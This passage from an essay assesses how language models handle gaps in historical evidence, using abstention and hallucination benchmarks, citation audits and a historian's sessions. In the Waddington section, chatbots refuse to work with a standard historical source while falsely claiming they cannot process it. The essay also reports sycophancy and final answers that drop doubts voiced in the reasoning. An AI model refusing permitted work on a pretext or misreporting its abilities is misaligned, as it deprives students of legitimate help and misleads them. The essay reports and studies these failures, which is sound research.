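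Sui and colleagues would reply that they want models to offer scholars several possibilities to weigh, each limited by the evidence, and that they don't claim to recover the truth. They also plan to add safeguards and record where each suggestion comes from. This defence is reasonable, and the method resembles the ranked restorations that epigraphers already use. A historian who saw both the grand jury and the rally would have two leads to follow.

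The experiment, however, tested whether a model could name a single missing event. Each model gave one answer to each prompt, with random sampling turned off. The basic instructions asked for the "exact missing event" in one sentence with no commentary, which left no room for alternatives or an explanation of the evidence. The role that produced the best result also told the model to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference" when evidence was sparse. Under the scoring that Sui and colleagues used, a model that left the gap open would have failed every question. A closer test of the proposal would ask for ten possible events, with the documents that support each, and measure how often the hidden event was among them and whether the model's confidence matched its success. It would also include timelines with no event to find, so that a model could earn credit for Hartman's kind of restraint.

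## What tests on historical and factual questions show

Researchers have tested language models on tens of thousands of historical questions and tens of thousands of unanswerable ones, but rarely on historical questions that have no answer. History tests tend to have an answer for every question, while most collections of unanswerable questions come from other subjects, such as mathematics and medicine. A large history test from 2024 is a partial exception, because its answer key records whether scholars have direct evidence for a fact or have inferred it.

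### Documented or inferred

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions made from the Seshat Global History Databank, which has collected information about past societies since 2011. Each entry records whether a society had a characteristic such as shields, debt relief or hereditary status in a given period, and gives a written justification with references. The test uses about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies, most of them between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE.

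A model has to choose among "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". The two inferred answers are for cases where direct evidence is thin or missing but indirect evidence supports one answer. For example, the answer key lists professional military officers in the French kingdom between 987 and 1150 as "inferred present" because the constable was one of the four great officers of the crown under Philip I. This makes such officers likely but does not document them. A model that knows the history but misjudges the evidence gets the question wrong.

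Nearly half of the correct answers (47 per cent) are "present", so a program that always chose "present" would look better than it deserves. The researchers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the success rates for the four answers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is $k$, and $c_k is the number of those the model got right. The program that always chose "present" would score 100 per cent on questions with that answer and zero on questions with the other three, for a balanced accuracy of 25 per cent, the same as random guessing.

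Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024 and also scored them on "present" and "absent" alone. The last column of the table gives the plain share of correct answers, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page that lists results for the same seven models. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Balanced, four answers | Balanced, two answers | Plain accuracy, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
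| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40.8 | 62.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 39.5 | 62.6 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6 | 57.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.6 | 57.6 | 38.9 |
| Always "present" | 25 | 50 | 47 |

By plain accuracy, two of the models did worse than the program that always answers "present", and Gemini barely beat it.

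Even when the models only had to get presence or absence right, their two-answer scores were between 58 and 63 per cent, where chance is 50. This suggests that they often didn't know the facts, so their errors may not mean that they couldn't tell evidence from inference. A better measure of how well a model understands the evidence would be how often it chose the right kind of evidence on the questions where it got presence or absence right. GPT-4o favoured the inferred answers for both presence and absence, so it may have been using "inferred" as a way to hedge.

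The answer key is also not entirely clear-cut. The researchers showed the models four worked examples before each question, and some of these blur the distinction between "absent" and "inferred absent". One gives "absent" for war dogs in the Basin of Mexico before 2000 BCE because a historian lists war dogs among the things the Spanish introduced in the sixteenth century, which is a reasonable inference. Another gives "absent" for the risk of death in Akkadian rituals because a detailed source doesn't mention it, while a third gives "inferred absent" for fasting in Tokugawa Japan for much the same reason. A careful historian could lose points on such questions. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge, but they didn't give the test to any experts and leave a comparison with people to future work.

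The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores. As printed, the general instructions use B for "absent" and D for "inferred absent", but the questions use B for "inferred present" and D for "absent". If the models received both versions, some may have reached the right answer but given the wrong letter.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3 per cent on societies between 8000 and 6000 BCE but only 38.7 per cent on those after 1500 CE, although far more text exists about the later ones. General knowledge may be enough to answer many of the early questions. For example, one concerns written fiction between 7800 and 7200 BCE, thousands of years before writing was invented. The model also scored lower on Europe (44.4 per cent) than on Latin America (49.2 per cent), though higher than on Oceania (38.0 per cent).

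HiST-LLM's biggest limitation for studying uncertainty is that none of its questions has "unknown" as the answer. The databank records what is unknown and what scholars contest, but every question in the test has one of four other answers, and Hauser and colleagues don't explain how they excluded the remaining entries. They also instructed the models to answer even when unsure. HiST-LLM therefore tests whether a model can distinguish documented matters from inferred ones, but not whether it would recognise that a matter is unrecorded or disputed.

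### Questions that call for abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, covered the opposite case. They reviewed 82 existing sets of questions, kept the suitable ones and added some of their own, ending up with 20 sets and more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They sorted these into six kinds. The examples in the table are invented:

| Kind | Why a direct answer is wrong | Example |
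|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No documented and generally accepted answer exists | Why did Shakespeare leave Stratford? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which year did Elizabeth I marry? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who wrote the newest biography of Shakespeare? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person giving it | Was Shakespeare a greater playwright than Marlowe? |
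| Underspecified context | The information supplied lacks a necessary detail | A mason earned fourpence a day. What did he earn that year? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | When did Henry become king? |

The main measure was *recall*, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Leading models did well only on questions with unknown answers. The researchers also included answerable questions, and models seldom abstained on them.

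That is encouraging for history, since the "answer unknown" category includes lost records. It also fits the expectation that models learn famous gaps in evidence as they learn other often-repeated facts. But the category mixes unrecorded matters, such as why Shakespeare left Stratford, with disputed ones, such as who wrote *Groatsworth*, where a model should report the rival views instead of declining to answer. Its questions may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable than an ordinary-looking question about Hugh of Thaxted's birth.

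The scoring is also coarse. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. It counted "I don't know", caveats and partial answers all as abstentions. A model could therefore get full marks for replying "I'm not sure" when nobody knows the answer, or "nobody knows" when the answer is known but the model lacks it.

Average abstention recall hardly changed across versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and training in reasoning made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that recall was 24 per cent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary assistants they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had concentrated on. When they let one of the models reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, it solved more problems,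 but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, much as Liu and colleagues found with unsolvable mathematics.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its post-training to see which stages made it worse at abstaining. Training on sample conversations and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced it. Shi, Zhao and Song measured a similar reduction when they trained models only on solvable problems. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it makes a model better at judging evidence.

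All the models in that study date from 2024 or early 2025. Developers have since had time to try rewards that favour abstention, and results from late 2026 suggest that reasoning and abstention are compatible.

### How often a model guesses

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six fields, one of which is the humanities and social sciences. The company's main concern was the one that Kalai and colleagues raised, that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess. It therefore publishes a *hallucination rate*:

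$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The correct answers aren't in this formula. It covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. There is also a net score, which adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one. Two invented models, each asked 100 questions, show how these measures can disagree:

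| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong share of answers given (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 20 | 32 | 16 |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate because it usually abstains when it lacks the answer. But the answers it does give are more likely to be wrong, because it can answer far fewer questions correctly. The hallucination rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so the share of given answers that are wrong is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a date.

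At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent.

These figures allow some further calculation. If a model's accuracy is $a$, it gets $1-a$ of the questions not right and answers a share $h$ of those wrongly, so its net score as a fraction is

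$$N = a - h(1-a)$$

For Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply an accuracy of about 59 per cent, with about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. For Fable 5.1, an accuracy of 68 per cent and a net score of 46 imply about 22 wrong answers per hundred and a hallucination rate near 70 per cent. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it was far more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Argon gave only two to four wrong answers per hundred, but it often gave no full answer. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46, which means Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A genealogist who can check every date might prefer Fable 5.1, because it would suggest more correct ones.

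The improvement over one year is large. When the test came out in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was a little under 30 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. All but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly, and the best net score was only slightly above zero. The comparison probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Argon and Carbon both reason before they answer, so reasoning doesn't inevitably cause the harm that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

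None of this shows how a model handles gaps in the historical record. Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so abstaining signals a gap in the model's knowledge rather than in the record. If a model falsely replied "no record survives" to a question about a documented event, the test would probably count the question as not attempted and deduct nothing. A developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to make such claims freely. A history test would have to include questions about both documented and unrecorded events and penalise false claims that no record survives, as suitable training would.

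### Findings that have expired

After a year of such rapid change, some older research may no longer apply. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

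| Verdict | Findings | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44 |
| Weakened | 17 | 34 |
| Persists | 8 | 16 |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6 |

Most of the findings that no longer hold concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or losing track of a fact in the middle of a long text. They also included abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it and inventing references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented any. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on their work, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

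The verdict "expired" describes a trend across models, some of which still invent references. If the effect is simply the rate of invented references, a fifth of 55 per cent is still 11 per cent. Hallucination in niche subjects has only weakened. That result is more relevant to historians than the one about literature reviews, since subjects like medieval building accounts are very niche. One of the three findings that strengthened, models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, is also a concern for anyone who asks a model to assess a favourite theory.

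Queen and Zou picked widely cited findings, which may make current models look better than they are, because developers have the strongest reasons to fix well-known failures. Their selection also leaves out failures that nobody has named or measured. Still, the study is a good reason not to quote a failure rate from 2023, or even from early 2025, as if it described current models. That applies to HiST-LLM's 46 per cent and to AbstentionBench's findings on reasoning.

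### Invented references in published papers

Leading models have almost stopped inventing references, but published papers contain more invented references than before. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, counting a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases.

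| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 4 |
| End of 2025 | 51.3 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 |

The two results are compatible. A biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. Many people also use older or weaker models than the ones that do best in tests. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that Topaz thinks the increase is probably due to wider use of models, including older ones. Growth in use can outweigh a large improvement in quality. If the share of references that a model invents fell from 55 to 1 per cent while people asked for a hundred times as many, the number of invented references would still nearly double. The audit can't prove that language models wrote the fabricated references, and the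 team also mentions paper mills, which sell fake research.

The fabricated references are hard to spot by eye because they fit the paper's subject, name real researchers and have plausible dates. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to the problem in 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

Historians would find it harder to run an audit like this. A program can look up an article's title in four databases within seconds, but no database lists every letter, charter and court roll, and a made-up shelfmark looks much like a real one. The decline in invented article titles may not extend to invented archival references, because developers can't check those automatically either. Fan and colleagues also found that a genuine reference often doesn't support the claim attached to it, an error that the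 audit would miss.

### Failures from a historian's sessions

Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds whose students work on genocide and political violence, is less inclined to expect the problems to fade. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) describes sessions with seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and sorts their failures into four kinds.

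In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four gave detailed, well-organised answers, but none mentioned Indigenous forest management, which mainstream environmental research documents extensively. Waddington calls this kind of omission *structural absence*. A newer model also left it out in March 2026. When Waddington asked why, the systems apologised and supplied the missing material, but they explained the omission only after Waddington pressed a second time.

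In *governed suppression*, a system declines to work with a source and gives a misleading reason. Waddington gave one chatbot a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler set out his war plans. Undergraduates have studied the memorandum for decades, but the chatbot replied that it was a language model and lacked the capacity to help. Another time, a system began to read the record of a conference between Hitler and his commanders, identified its title and date, and then claimed that it could not process the document.

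In the third kind, *representational distortion*, a system has the material but misdescribes it. One system described an antisemitic German election poster confidently and in detail, but identified caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealised "Aryans", which reversed the poster's meaning.

The last is *epistemic instability*. Asked to analyse a passage from *Mein Kampf*, Gemini attributed it to a book by the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied a plausible context to match. ChatGPT's answers about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, changed from one session to the next. In the first session, it named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but also cited a mention of the book in Goebbels' diary, which Waddington confirmed. In a later session, it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. In a third, it gave a supposedly scholarly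 link that led to a neo-Nazi edition.

In the same essay, Waddington describes benefits of the technology, including databases built in days instead of months and a lead to Japanese foreign ministry records that Waddington had not known about. But Waddington argues that the four failures are "not bugs awaiting a patch", because they recur in systems with different training data, different stated values and, in DeepSeek's case, different government rules.

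### Whether these failures will fade

Queen and Zou can measure how often a failure occurs and whether it is becoming rarer, provided that someone has defined it well enough to count. Waddington's sessions can show that a failure happens and what it looks like to a specialist, including kinds of failure that no test covers. They can't show how common a failure is, because the essay gives no totals, and a historian who remembers four striking errors may also have received hundreds of unremarkable answers.

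Waddington's argument from recurrence is also weaker than it first appears. If systems from several companies fail in the same way, they probably share a cause, but developers may still be able to remove it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both invented many references when Fan and colleagues tested them without web search, but Queen and Zou found few invented references in newer models from the same two companies. The two studies used different prompts, so their results aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, but they make it hard to argue that a failure must be permanent because every system has it.

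Some of the four failures are more likely to fade than others. Wrong attributions, like the Liddell Hart one, are closest to what AA-Omniscience measures, and the best models now make far fewer such errors. Misreading a poster is a failure of ability, the type that most often disappeared in Queen and Zou's study, though none of the evidence here tests this for historical images.

Suppression depends on rules that a company chooses, so the next update could end it or make it stricter. A refusal such as "I can't process this document" also sounds like an honest statement of ignorance, and a student might conclude that the file was damaged. A test that counted only whether a model had declined would treat suppression and real ignorance alike.

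Waddington's case is strongest on omission. The models left Indigenous forest management out of their first answers but could describe it when asked, and every sentence in those first answers may have been true. A test with an answer key can't detect this because it checks what a model states, not what a good answer would have included. A model could reach 100 per cent accuracy with no hallucinations and still leave the same material out. Historians face the same problem with an archive that preserved only one side's letters, since nothing in the text shows where something is missing.

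Omissions should still be measurable. Specialists could list what an adequate answer to each of several hundred questions must cover, and researchers could count what each model leaves out and repeat the count every year. Until someone does this, one prompt in June 2025 and a repetition nine months later show that the problem exists, but not that it will last. The model's explanation that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework" adds little, because the model generated it in reply to a challenge, and Waddington warns that such explanations are no more reliable than the rest of a system's output.

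### A name that looked invented

A case from late 2026 shows the opposite risk, that a historian dismisses a correct answer. Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, tried OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. While researching the Canadian fur trade, he had found some views in a book from 1808 and wanted to know who had made them. He gave the model a few guesses. After 22 minutes, it rejected them and named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot.

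Humphries had never heard of the man the model named and assumed that the name was a hallucination. But the model also cited a travel journal on microfilm at Cleveland State University. The 162-page journal exists, and its author was a minor French nobleman who had fled to Canada from the Revolution. When asked how it had found him, the model cited a single footnote in a 2014 French doctoral thesis about noble families in exile. The only other trace Humphries could find was a remark in a fur trader's diary that a Count Chabot had visited Fort William.

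This single success was reported because it was remarkable, and it doesn't show how often the model would have named the wrong man. The case also illustrates why even a specialist can't reliably spot an invented name by the fact that he doesn't recognize it. This name looked no more credible than that of the typist on Saipan whom Gemini invented for Jordan Sand. Humphries could tell it was real only because the answer came with a reference to a document that he could order and read.

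It also shows how hard it would be to write the missing history test. The artist's name had been documented in a journal that specialists in the period overlooked. A careful historian writing an answer key in 2025 might well have labelled the artist "unknown", and a model that correctly answered "Chabot" would then have lost the point.
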